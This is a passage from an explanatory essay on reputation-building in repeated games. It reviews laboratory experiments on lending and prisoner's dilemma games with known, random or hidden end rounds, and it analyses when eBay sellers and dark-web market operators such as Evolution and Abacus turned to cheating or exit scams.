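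The denominator is the total chance that the current loan is repaid, counting both kinds of borrower, and therefore equals p/b. The current lender needs this chance to be at least b, so he lends if p ≥ b². With three loans left, the selfish borrower has to raise the belief to b² rather than b. The chance of repayment becomes p/b², and the lender needs p ≥ b³. Each additional round multiplies the required belief by b, so with n rounds left a lender needs a belief of only bⁿ.

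| Rounds left, including this one | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in honesty needed to lend | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

A lender who would need 79% confidence that a borrower isn't selfish to make a single loan can make the first of five loans with 31% confidence, because even a selfish borrower will probably repay the first loan to get the later ones.

In one of Camerer and Weigelt's designs, 33% of the borrowers were honest, and the lenders knew this. The next table shows a borrower in that design who receives and repays every loan, with b rounded to 0.79.

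| Round | Lender's belief that she is honest | Chance that a selfish borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 59% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0% |

In the first three rounds, a belief of 0.33 that the borrower is not selfish is enough for the next lender to lend, so a selfish borrower has no reason to default. The lender in round 5 needs 0.39, so from round 4 on, a selfish borrower defaults with a probability that rises each round. Each repayment then raises the belief just enough to leave the next lender indifferent between lending and refusing.

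The lenders also have to randomize. In round 7, a selfish borrower who defaults gets 150 and then 10 in round 8, for a total of 160. If she repays, she gets 60 and then 150 if the last lender lends, or 10 if he doesn't. The two choices are worth the same to her if the last lender lends with a probability of 9/14, or about 64%. The probability of lending is the same in every round from 5 to 8.

A spotless record is therefore weak evidence near the end. The first three repayments don't change the lender's belief, because both kinds of borrower make them. After seven repayments in a row, he is only 79% sure that the borrower is honest, and 21 of every 100 borrowers with that record will keep his money. A lender who assumed that selfish borrowers repay half the time in every round would put the probability of honesty after seven repayments at 98%. A longer history doesn't help either. In a series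 of 80 loans, a selfish borrower would always repay the first 75, so the lender would know no more about her after the 75th than before the first.

### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt had each borrower face eight lenders in turn, who could see how all the earlier loans had turned out. The researchers made some borrowers honest by paying them more for repaying than for defaulting. These were 10% of the borrowers in three experiments and 33% in three others.

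After many repetitions, play was roughly as the model predicts. Selfish borrowers repaid early loans, and defaults became more frequent with almost every round. But these borrowers repaid more often than the model predicts, and kept repaying until later in the match.

Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders trusted borrowers more than the announced percentages justified. They called this extra trust a "homemade" prior and put it at 17%. In the 33% design, a lender who thinks 17% of the supposedly selfish borrowers will behave honestly anyway puts the initial probability of honest behavior at 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or 0.44. Selfish borrowers should then begin to default in round 5 instead of round 4.

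The same 17% fitted the sessions with 10% honest borrowers. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions in which no borrower had been given a reason to repay, and found about 17% again. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because, as Schmidt points out, each estimate uses only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted.

Schmidt re-estimated the model from every decision, allowing some share of them to be random. For the sessions without honest borrowers, the model fitted best when all the decisions were random, which means it explained nothing. Adding homemade trust reduced the random share to 48% in the first third of the sessions and 19% in the last third. So some extra trust seems necessary. But the amount that fitted best varied between experimental designs, so the 17% is hard to apply to a new setting.

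Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted. In the basic model this is a mistake, because only selfish borrowers default. Schmidt proposes an alternative model in which everyone knows that a small share of actions go wrong, as when a check gets lost in the mail. A lender may then forgive a missed payment if the borrower has a good record and refuse to lend again if she has a poor one. This is probably closer to how businesses treat each other, but it also lets a selfish borrower with a strong enough reputation default before the end and still expect the next loan.

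Ochs and Neral (1992) tested the model more stringently in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They first repeated the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got much the same results. Then they lowered what a selfish borrower earned by defaulting.

The model predicts that when defaulting pays less, borrowers will behave as before and lenders will lend less, whereas common sense suggests that borrowers will default less and lenders will trust them more. In the model, a borrower's chance of repaying depends only on how sure the lenders need to be, and the lenders' payoffs had not changed. The lenders must adjust to keep her undecided between repaying and defaulting. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, for example, they would have to lend with a probability of 40/90, or 44%, instead of 64%. Both of the model's predictions failed. Behavior responded systematically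 to the new payoffs, but in a direction that the theory did not predict and homemade trust could not explain. The amount of homemade trust that Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data also differed from the earlier figure.

Schmidt lists several differences between the two experiments. Ochs and Neral used six rounds instead of eight, repaid loans automatically on behalf of honest borrowers, and had each borrower face the same lender throughout. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, an experiment with buyers and sellers and with firms defending a market, found that facing one partner instead of a series of them can matter, although in theory it makes no difference. Players who were building a reputation faced significantly more challenges from a long-term partner than from a series of short-term ones. Long-term partners have more reason to challenge because they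 can use what they learn in later rounds themselves, instead of leaving that benefit to others.

In the same experiment, reputation builders were more predictable than the model requires, because people don't randomize in the exact proportions that would make their records uninformative. Their past behavior was therefore more useful to a partner than the equilibrium implies. The lending table is better read as a warning about a skilled opponent than as a description of the average borrower.

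Lenders may simply repeat what has worked for them, without forming beliefs about a borrower's honesty. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) models some players this way, and a farsighted borrower exploits them by repaying early loans to "teach" them to lend. This model predicted behavior in repeated trust games better than a version of the reputation model that allows for mistakes. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) made the comparison stricter by first measuring the share of honest players in one-shot games, so that nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the data. Over 28 sessions of eight-round matches, the teaching model still fitted better, though only modestly. In both models, a selfish borrower repays early loans and defaults on a late one. But a lender who learns only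 from results is easier to exploit, since each repaid loan makes him more willing to offer the next.

### Telling players that the partner may be a computer

The lending experiments varied the number of honest borrowers. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) similarly varied whom players thought they might be facing. Embrey and colleagues describe the experiment's four versions, each with 200 decisions per person.

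| Version | What participants played |
|---|---|
| Partners | 20 matches of ten rounds |
| Computer50 | the same, with a 50% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | the same, with a 0.1% chance of the computer |
| Strangers | 200 single rounds, each with a new partner |

In almost every round, cooperation was highest in Computer50, followed by Partners, Computer0 and Strangers. The comparison between the two computer versions is the most informative, because participants in both knew that they might meet the program and only the probability differed. Cooperation was significantly higher with the 50% chance, but in the last two rounds it was about equal in most of the versions. This is the pattern to expect if selfish participants imitate cooperative ones. Someone who merely wants to profit from a cooperative partner has reason to cooperate for longer when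 such partners are common, but no more reason to cooperate at the very end.

By the end of the session, players in all three ten-round versions cooperated more than 60% of the time in round 1, at least half the time through round 6, and less than 10% of the time in round 10.

The Strangers could not build a reputation, and a purely selfish player in their position would always have defected. They cooperated less than 30% of the time in the last ten rounds, but cooperation never stopped entirely. Andreoni and Miller inferred that a good number of people are cooperative by nature, and that the reputations of players in the longer matches are therefore "well-deserved". This supports an assumption of the 1982 model, because selfish players can profit from imitating conditional cooperators only if some exist or others think they do. The samples were small, though, with just 14 participants in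 the Partners version.

Later experiments suggest that players calculate less than the model assumes. In one by Cox and others (2015), reported by Embrey and colleagues, first movers were shown how their partners had behaved in an earlier series of games. Cooperation rose, though removing much of the uncertainty about the partner should have reduced it if cooperation depended on that uncertainty. In another, Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of people play as teams and studied their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round sooner, but did not consider that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

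A player's choices outside the game can reveal more than a record of cooperation within it. When Schneider and Weber (2013) let people choose how long their matches would be, conditional cooperators were more likely to commit to long ones.

### Four hundred matches in twenty days

Selfish players who cooperate only because others might be conditional cooperators may behave differently once they have had time to learn whether that is true. In an early version of their study, Embrey and colleagues forecast that cooperation would eventually unravel to zero, but too slowly to observe in a laboratory. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the forecast by bringing the same people back every weekday for four weeks.

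Of the 113 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 94 completed the experiment. Each day, participants played 20 ten-round matches with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection earned each player 3. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 7, and the cooperator earned 1. Participants played an average of 375 matches each over the whole experiment.

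In the first week, much as the forecast implied, players settled on threshold strategies and began defecting earlier from one day to the next. After about day 7, the daily changes were too small to detect. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 still fell slightly during each day's session but recovered by the next day. Across the whole experiment, players cooperated more than 84% of the time.

Mao and colleagues found two groups behind this average. Of the 94 players, 58 started out cooperating to the end of each match and later switched to defecting from round 10, 9, 8 or 7. The other 36, almost 40%, whom the researchers call resilient cooperators, kept to conditional cooperation in at least 80% of their matches from day 7 onwards. If conditional cooperators made up 40% of the population, two of them would meet in 16% of matches, which is consistent with the 15% to 20% of matches in which nobody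 defected. In a survey afterwards, 38 players said they had deliberately refused to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36.

From the second day on, resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the other players. To see why their presence stopped the unravelling, suppose 40% of players are resilient cooperators and the rest defect from round 8. Once either partner defects, both defect for the rest of the match. A player can then expect these totals over ten rounds.

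| Player defects from | Against a selfish partner | Against a resilient cooperator | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| round 7 | 46 | 46 | 46.0 |
| round 8 | 44 | 48 | 45.6 |
| round 9 | 42 | 50 | 45.2 |
| round 10 | 42 | 52 | 46.0 |
| never | 42 | 50 | 45.2 |

If there were no resilient cooperators, only the first column of totals would matter, and cooperation would unravel. Because there are some, a selfish player does just as well by waiting until round 10 to defect as by starting in round 7. If the others defected from round 7, waiting would be better than defecting in round 6. Once play had settled in the experiment, selfish players first defected in round 8.2 on average.

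The table also suggests that resilient players gave up little by cooperating. Never defecting earns 45.2 points, less than 2% below the 46 earned by the best plan. The gap in players' earnings was statistically clear, but these payoffs were not a strong test of their principles.

Mao and colleagues simulated players who learn from experience. Without resilient cooperators, cooperation unraveled back to the first round within 400 matches. It held steady for 4,000 matches when 40% of the players were resilient cooperators, and the tipping point was at about 10%.

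A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose that every selfish player defects from round 1, except one who cooperates until round 10. Against another selfish player she loses 2 points, because she cooperates once with a defector. Against a resilient cooperator she gains 18, which is 2 points for each of nine rounds of cooperation. She comes out ahead on average if more than one partner in ten is a resilient cooperator. In the notation used earlier, the share required is ℓ/(ℓ + H − 1). The temptation g does not affect this share, because she collects T from a resilient cooperator once under either plan.

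### Why the forecast and the long experiment differ

The same formula applies to the shorter experiments. For Embrey and colleagues' students, the data give only an upper limit on the actual share of lasting cooperators. If two lasting cooperators always cooperate to the end when they meet, the last-round cooperation rate must be at least the square of their share. That rate averaged 3% and 4% in the later matches, so the shares would be at most about 17% and 20%.

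| Game | Share needed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 10% | about 40% |
| Selten and Stoecker | 12% | 9% (3 of 35 students) |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy, 8 rounds | 17% | at most 17% |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult, 8 rounds | 29% | at most 20% |

These comparisons are rough, but they make the disagreement look smaller. It is reasonable to expect cooperation to decline in a population with few lasting cooperators, and it also declines in Mao and colleagues' simulation when there are none. The share of lasting cooperators was well above the tipping point among their participants, but near or below it among the students in the other experiments.

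Part of the difference comes from the payoffs. Mao and colleagues' game, with g and ℓ both equal to 1 and ten rounds to play, was among the most favorable to cooperation that anyone has tested. They expect the share of resilient cooperators to change with the payoffs and the length of the match, but they did not vary either.

The participants also differed, since the other two experiments used university students, while Mao and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 61 and came from 31 US states. On the first day, they cooperated in more than 80% of first rounds, compared with the usual 40% to 60%. Volunteers who agree to return for twenty days may also be unusually dependable, although the 19 who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed.

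Running the experiment for more than one day gave the unravelling time to finish, and it also showed that some cooperators were less steadfast than they had seemed. On the first day, well over 40% of the players looked like conditional cooperators. One who later gave up explained that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again", and moved from defecting in the last round to defecting in the ninth and then the eighth. A single-session experiment would have counted this player as a lasting cooperator.

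Players in the long experiment could also work out that they would meet the same people many times, which favored cooperation. They were anonymous, but a counter in the waiting room showed roughly how many others there were. Some wrote in the survey that these repeated meetings made cooperating the rational choice. Each may have hoped to keep the whole group cooperative, which would be a selfish reason for never defecting first. It is still unknown whether as many people would keep cooperating in a large market, where they never expect to meet the same partner again.

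## Experiments in which the end is hidden, random or announced on arrival

In most of the experiments so far, the players knew which round was the last. Common advice is to keep the end uncertain, so that backward induction has no obvious round to start from and a partner cannot time a defection to the end. Experiments support this for the final rounds, but the uncertainty also has a drawback in earlier rounds.

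### Random and fixed ends of the same expected length

People cooperate more in longer matches even when they know which round is the last, so a fair test of a random end needs a fixed match of similar length for comparison. Dal Bó (2004) ran such a test in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, one participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued, and the probability of continuing, δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, matches had one, two or four rounds, which are the expected lengths at those values of δ. Participants knew the rule and never met the same partner twice.

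The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in each of the first four rounds, from the fourth match onwards.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10.3 | | | |
| Two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Random, δ = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

When players knew a match would last four rounds, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as in a single-round match. When the match ended at random, they cooperated more than three times as often in the fourth round. Their cooperation rate was also almost 12 percentage points higher at the start.

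The basin-of-attraction statistic cannot explain that early gap, because it has the same value for a four-round match as for a random match with δ = 3/4. In a four-round match, however, a player can cooperate three times and then defect without losing anything later. Players also did not simply overestimate how long random matches would last. When Dal Bó asked people in an additional experiment to estimate the length, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

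A random end supports cooperation only if another round is likely enough. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. The lowest probability of another round (δ) that can support cooperation is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. At δ = 1/2, both partners cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Players also seemed to carry habits over from earlier matches. At the same δ, those who had just come from longer random matches cooperated 38% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had come from single rounds.

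Even at δ = 3/4, cooperation fell from 46% in round 1 to about 25% in round 7. Some of this decline was probably retaliation against earlier defectors, and the round 7 figure covers only the matches that lasted that long. These averages can't show whether players were also guessing when the match would end.

### One long match

In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) found much less difference between known and uncertain ends. Eighty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, each played one match, with ten pairs in each of four versions. Players got 800 points each for mutual cooperation and 350 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the cooperator got 50.

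All the students knew they would play at least 22 rounds. In the known version, the match ended there. In the hidden version, it went on to round 28, but the instructions did not mention this. In the two random versions, δ was 1/6 or 5/6 from round 22 onwards. The last column below follows from the other two.

| End of the match | Cooperation, rounds 1 to 22 | Rounds 1 to 19 | Rounds 20 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
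| Known | 41.8% | 44.2% | 27% |
| Hidden | 51.1% | 48.7% | 67% |
| Random, δ = 1/6 | 60.0% | 61.8% | 48% |
| Random, δ = 5/6 | 61.3% | 62.4% | 55% |

Average cooperation did not differ statistically significantly between the versions. In the version with a known end, however, cooperation was significantly lower in rounds 20, 21 and 22 than before. No other version had a comparable drop.

The averages are weak evidence that the kind of end makes no difference, because pairs varied widely and each version had only ten of them. With a known end, one pair cooperated at all 44 opportunities and another cooperated only once. A true gap of 20 percentage points between versions could easily have gone undetected.

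Experience probably explains part of the disagreement with Dal Bó. The published version of the London study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2012), suggests that people may need to play several matches before backward induction much affects their choices. Dal Bó's data fit this. His subjects, like the London students, hardly responded to the termination rule in their first three matches, when cooperation averaged about 32% with δ = 3/4 and 31% with four known rounds. In later matches the figures were about 38% and 21%.

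The payoffs and the length of the match also matter. In a 22-round match with the London payoffs, following the grim rule is better than always defecting if there is even a 3% chance that the partner follows it too. In Dal Bó's four-round matches, that chance had to be 31% or 35%, depending on the payoffs. Knowing when the London match would end therefore did little to weaken players' reasons to cooperate early. All four versions also guaranteed the same 22 rounds, so players had little reason to behave differently until near the end.

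The students' behavior near round 22 suggests that they weren't calculating closely. When δ was 1/6, round 22 had a five-in-six chance of being the last. A player who defected on a cooperator in that round gained 200 points and could expect to lose only 90 later, because on average 0.2 more rounds would follow. Yet cooperation in rounds 20 to 22 averaged 48%.

### Announcing the last round when it comes

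A match can have a random length and still have a last round that the players recognize when it arrives. A customer may not know for years when she will switch suppliers, but she knows when she places her final order. Reuben and Suetens recreated this situation with 180 people, using three versions of the experiment with 30 pairs in each. In the main version, described earlier, players made one choice in case the round was the last and one in case it was not. In the two control versions, the experimenters told players before each round whether it was the last.

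The random length did little to prevent defection once players could recognize the last round. In the main version, cooperation was 48% in rounds after which the match continued and 15% in last rounds. In the control version closest to ordinary play, where nobody made plans in advance, it was 42% and 20%. The gap in this control version is only weakly significant on its own, but behavior did not differ significantly between the three versions.

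Cooperation can fall in the last round because strategic players no longer have a reason to cooperate, or because other players expect their partner to defect. Second movers' plans distinguish these causes, because each plan included a reply to a first mover who had already cooperated.

| Second mover's plan | If the match continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | 44% |
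| Strategic cooperation | copy the first mover | defect | 33% |
| Conditional cooperation | copy the first mover | copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 5% |
| Other | | | 13% |

Strategic plans accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative actions. Most second movers kept the same kind of plan from one round to the next, so they probably weren't choosing at random.

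A first mover's choice depends on whether he expects the second mover to return cooperation. If he cooperates, he gets 22 points if she does too and 10 if she doesn't. If they both defect, he gets 15. Even a selfish first mover should therefore cooperate in the last round if the chance that she will reciprocate is above 5/12, or 42%. Second movers returned cooperation in the last round only 21% of the time. First movers seem to have anticipated this, since 42% of their plans were to cooperate while the match continued and defect in the last round.

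Reuben and Suetens used these choices to break down the drop in cooperation, which was 32.9 percentage points among the pairs that actually played together. First movers' expectations accounted for 18.6 points, second movers' loss of motive for 13.6, and second movers' responses to more defection by first movers for the remaining 0.8. More than half of the drop therefore came from people who expected their partners to defect. They were mostly right, but some might have cooperated to the end with a partner they could trust.

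### Guessing the last round

When nobody announces the last round, players may guess it. Such guesses are hard to detect in matches between people, because a player who stops cooperating may only be afraid that the partner is about to stop. Duffy and colleagues removed that fear by pairing people with a computer program that never defects first. Cooperating for a while and then defecting was never the best plan, whether δ was above or below the threshold of 0.5.

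The 2026 version of the study covers the original 100 students, 149 workers on Mechanical Turk, and 101 students who played longer matches with δ as high as 0.85. In the original group, cooperation fell as a match went on. After allowing for δ and for the player's own earlier defections, students were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round 3 than in round 1, and 19 points less likely in round 4. Among the online workers, cooperation fell clearly only in round 5, by 13 points. The decline was also less clear in the longer matches.

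Duffy and colleagues now use the term "end-timing" for cooperating at first and then defecting for the rest of the match. With practice, it rose from 10% to 14% of matches among the original students and from 8% to 12% among the online workers. In each of the three groups, at least two thirds of the players did it at least once.

Some of this was surely confusion. About half of the players in the first two groups also went back to cooperating after they had defected, which can only lower their score against this program. But confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fall in cooperation was steeper among students who did well on a test of careful reasoning. In round 4, the fall was 28 points for the higher-scoring students and 10 points for the others.

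One student in the group with longer matches shows the guessing especially clearly. The table lists every match that lasted long enough for this student to switch from cooperating to defecting, except one with δ = 0.4.

| δ | Expected number of rounds | Round of the student's first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5, 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6, 6, 7 |

The student treated the average length as a deadline. But at δ = 0.75, a match that has reached round 4 will last three more rounds on average, the same as a match in round 1. Defecting gains 45 points once and loses 45 in every later round, so the student could expect to lose 135 points to gain 45.

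Sometimes the guess was right. In one match with δ = 0.85, the student defected in what turned out to be the last round, for a profit of 45 points. In another match with the same δ, the student again defected in round 6, but play went on to round 15. The student finished with 765 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 1,125. In the original group, where matches were short, a few lucky players scored more than the best strategy would have, but nobody did so in the longer matches.

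In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024), each member of a four-person group received five tokens per round. Players earned $1 for each token they kept, while each token they contributed paid $0.50 to every member of the group. Some groups played exactly six rounds, some played exactly eleven, and others had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round. In all three versions, players began by contributing about half of their tokens. In the eleven-round version, contributions later fell to about half a token per person.

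Contributions stayed fairly steady with the random end, apart from a dip in round 5. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players expected about six rounds and tried to defect just before the end, then resumed contributing when the game continued. This is plausible, but only about half of the 15 groups could be expected to reach round 5, so the dip may be due to chance.

### Choosing not to know

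If knowing the end date is harmful, partners might do better to refuse to learn it. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments*, gave 384 people this choice in matches of 7 to 17 rounds. Everyone knew this range, and before the match each player could choose whether to learn the exact number.

Players who did not know the number could still work out that the danger would grow. Lengths of 11, 12 and 13 rounds had a probability of 4% each, and every other length had 11%. For a match that has got as far as a given round, the chance that this round is the last is therefore:

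| Round | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is the last | 11% | 16% | 8% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

In theory, hiding the number of rounds should help a great deal. If a selfish player's partner will never defect first, waiting one more round before defecting gives her R instead of T now, and T instead of P in the next round if there is one. She does better by waiting if the chance of another round is above (T − R)/(T − P), the same threshold as in a match with constant δ. The two players had different payoffs, so the threshold was 44% for one and 54% for the other. The first should wait until round 17 and the second until round 16. Only 22% of matches reach round 16, so in most matches neither player would ever defect.

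Each player can work this out about the other, so the unravelling can start from round 16. A fixed upper limit makes this possible even if nobody knows the actual length.

In the experiment, pairs in which neither player knew the length of the match cooperated more in the first round than pairs in which both knew it, and they avoided the usual drop at the end. But they cooperated less in the middle, and their average payoffs were no higher. Cooperation declined even faster when players didn't know whether their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant of the length. Bruttel and colleagues had predicted such a decline because, once the minimum number of rounds has passed, a conditional cooperator may fear in every round that it is the last and that the partner will defect. People who decline to learn the length may also differ from those who ask for it, so the missing information may not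 be the only cause of these results.

Hiding the end therefore spreads the risk of defection over many rounds instead of removing it. Players who only suspect an end can't tell which rounds call for caution, as they could if they knew the date. Each guesses privately, perhaps from the average length or the guaranteed minimum, and whoever guesses the earlier date has reason to defect first. Hiding the end is worst for a player whose partner controls or knows the date, because the partner can still defect in the last round and the player has no warning that it is the last.

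## Online sellers who cheat before they leave

An online seller can decide to close her account months before anyone else knows. Her customers still expect to trade with her again, and her ratings still show years of good service. She is like a player in a repeated game who knows which round is the last when her partner doesn't. Researchers have looked for late defection among sellers on eBay and on anonymous drug markets, where a cheated customer can't go to court.

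### Bad ratings before sellers leave eBay

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) used buyers' ratings to reconstruct the histories of individual eBay sellers, so they could compare each seller's sales and ratings with her own earlier record. According to Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), who later studied drug sellers in a similar way in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, the eBay sellers sold IBM Thinkpad laptops, collectible coins and a 1998 Beanie Babies teddy bear. Buyers rated only 0.3% of the eBay sales negative and 0.4% neutral.

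A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before her first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, though they did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

Planned exit would explain why sellers get a larger share of negative ratings in their last sales than over their lifetimes. A seller who is about to close can take orders that she will never ship, or stop answering complaints, because bad ratings can no longer reduce her future sales. But bad luck would produce the same pattern if bad ratings drive sellers out. Suppose a seller gets a negative rating on a random 1% of her sales and quits after the third one, which comes on sale 300. Her last 25 sales must include that third rating, and on average they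 include 0.16 of the other two. On average, then, 4.6% of her last 25 sales are negative, compared with 1% over her lifetime, although her service never changed.

Some evidence suggests that bad luck, or at least a bad record, causes sellers to leave. In an earlier version of the eBay study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) treated exit as a secret change of identity, which becomes more likely as a seller's record gets worse. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that drug sellers with poor ratings were more likely to leave a platform before it closed.

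A bad rating can also give an honest seller a reason to start cheating. Suppose a seller has a 90% chance of staying in business from each week to the next. If her sales grow by 5% a week, she can expect future sales worth about 17 times this week's. If they shrink by 8% a week, she can expect less than 5 times this week's. No business keeps the same growth rate forever, but she has less to lose by cheating after the first bad rating. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations, because they don't show when a seller decided to leave.

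### How Evolution closed

The intention is easier to see in an exit scam, in which a business closes and keeps the money customers have paid or deposited. Exit scams are common on the drug markets of the dark web, the part of the internet people reach through anonymizing software. These markets look much like eBay or Amazon, but buyers pay in cryptocurrency and neither side reveals a legal name.

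Most platforms offer escrow to stop sellers from cheating. The buyer pays the platform, the seller ships the goods, and the platform passes the money to the seller once the buyer confirms delivery. A seller who never ships the goods is not paid, but the platform's operators can still take all the money they are holding.

Evolution opened in January 2014 and became the largest of these markets. Buyers rated 96.9% of its drug sales positive and 1.3% negative. Traders also knew the site for its stability and professionalism, as Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) note in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. Users could spend or withdraw the bitcoins in their accounts, but the operators ultimately controlled both those accounts and the escrow money.

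In mid-March 2015, withdrawals began to stall. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that the two administrators, who called themselves Kimble and Verto, blamed a surge of large withdrawal requests and promised to fix the problem within 24 hours. The site went offline before that deadline. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate from forum posts that traders took two or three days to start realizing what was happening, and by then they could no longer get their money out.

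Estimates of the loss differ widely. Pick (2015), in *Dark Net Drug Market Evolution Disappears with Over $12 Million in Bitcoin*, put it at up to 43,083 bitcoins. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite estimates of about 130,000 bitcoins, worth $34 million. Exchange rates can't explain the gap, because both figures are in bitcoins. Evolution's drug sales in February came to $12.8 million, and escrow normally released payments within a few weeks, so the lower figure fits the site's trade better. However, the operators also took account balances, which may have built up over longer.

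Evolution claimed to offer a safer kind of escrow, in which two of the three parties (buyer, seller and platform) had to approve each payment. Bhaskar and colleagues found that traders on these markets rarely used it, possibly because it made each sale more complicated.

Some users had worried about an exit scam at Agora, Evolution's main competitor, rather than at Evolution, because Agora was so often offline. When Agora's operators closed it later in 2015, they announced the closure and returned users' funds, as Janetos and Tilly (2017) describe in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*.

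### Why a cheat waits until trust is high

A good reputation increases how much a partner can steal. On the drug markets, buyers often let well-rated sellers "finalise early", releasing payment before the goods arrive. An established seller with 200 prepaid orders can keep the money from all of them without shipping anything, whereas a new seller who uses escrow gets nothing if she fails to ship.

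The operator of a market has a similar opportunity on a larger scale, but a larger market also earns him more commission. To see when stealing pays more, suppose an operator holds $12 million and honestly earns $150,000 a week, from a 5% commission on $3 million in sales. Suppose the police also have a 2% chance each week of seizing everything. If he waits a week before stealing, he can expect his commission plus 98% of what the site holds by then.

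| Change in held money over the week | Steal now | Wait one week, then steal |
|---|---|---|
| falls 5% | $12.00 million | $11.32 million |
| no change | $12.00 million | $11.91 million |
| grows 1% | $12.00 million | $12.03 million |
| grows 5% | $12.00 million | $12.50 million |

While the market grows by more than about 0.8% a week, even a thief does better to run it honestly for another week. Once growth falls below that rate and is unlikely to recover, he does better to steal at once. If the risk of seizure were 1% instead of 2%, he would do better to wait even without growth. The size of the market doesn't affect this comparison as long as commission and held money grow in proportion. Size still matters, though, because some deterrents to cheating, such as guilt or the effort of starting again, don't grow with the sum stolen.

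Evolution's growth roughly fits this account. Its drug listings rose by 60% from October to December 2014, by 26% from December to February, and by only 7% from February to the day before it closed. But nobody outside the market knows why its operators chose that week to close it, and they may have been planning to do so for months.

A sudden inflow of customers makes stealing more attractive to an operator who expects the inflow to be temporary. After the police closed the first large drug market, Silk Road, in October 2013, listings on the small Sheep Marketplace almost doubled in 13 days, from 4,358 to 8,457. Its owners disappeared with the money the following month. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace*, describes a similar sequence at Wall Street Market in 2019. Prosecutors allege that its three administrators took about $11 million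 soon after the site gained many new users and came to be regarded as the leading market.

Abacus Market went offline in July 2025, just after police closed a competitor and Abacus recorded its highest monthly sales, $6.3 million. In *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs says the cause was probably theft by the operators but does not rule out a secret police seizure. It also suggests that the market's success alarmed the operators, because the largest market is often the next police target. In the example above, rapid growth can raise both the weekly risk of seizure and the sum held.

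Abacus users quickly cut their deposits after the first reports of stalled withdrawals. Average daily deposits fell from $230,000 to $13,000, even though the administrator blamed the delays on new customers and a cyberattack. This limited further losses but could not recover money the operators already held. Stalled withdrawals are a late warning because the operators may already have begun to steal.

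Users can have information at risk as well as money. When the owner of Incognito Market closed it in March 2024, he took at least $1 million of users' deposits and then threatened to publish their transaction histories unless they paid him. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* that he had already made more than $6 million in profits from the site. He was sentenced in 2026 for drug and money-laundering offenses.

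A purchasing agent that places larger prepaid orders as a supplier's rating improves would create the same problem. Each good delivery would increase the amount the supplier could keep by not delivering the next order. Ratings from many small orders are also weak evidence of how a supplier will behave when a large sum is at stake.

### Few complaints, but frequent exit scams

Despite these thefts, most individual purchases seem to have gone well. Bhaskar and colleagues collected ratings for more than 1.5 million drug sales on five platforms, including Evolution and Agora. Across the five platforms, the share of positive ratings ranged from 94.5% to 96.9%, and the share of negative ratings ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

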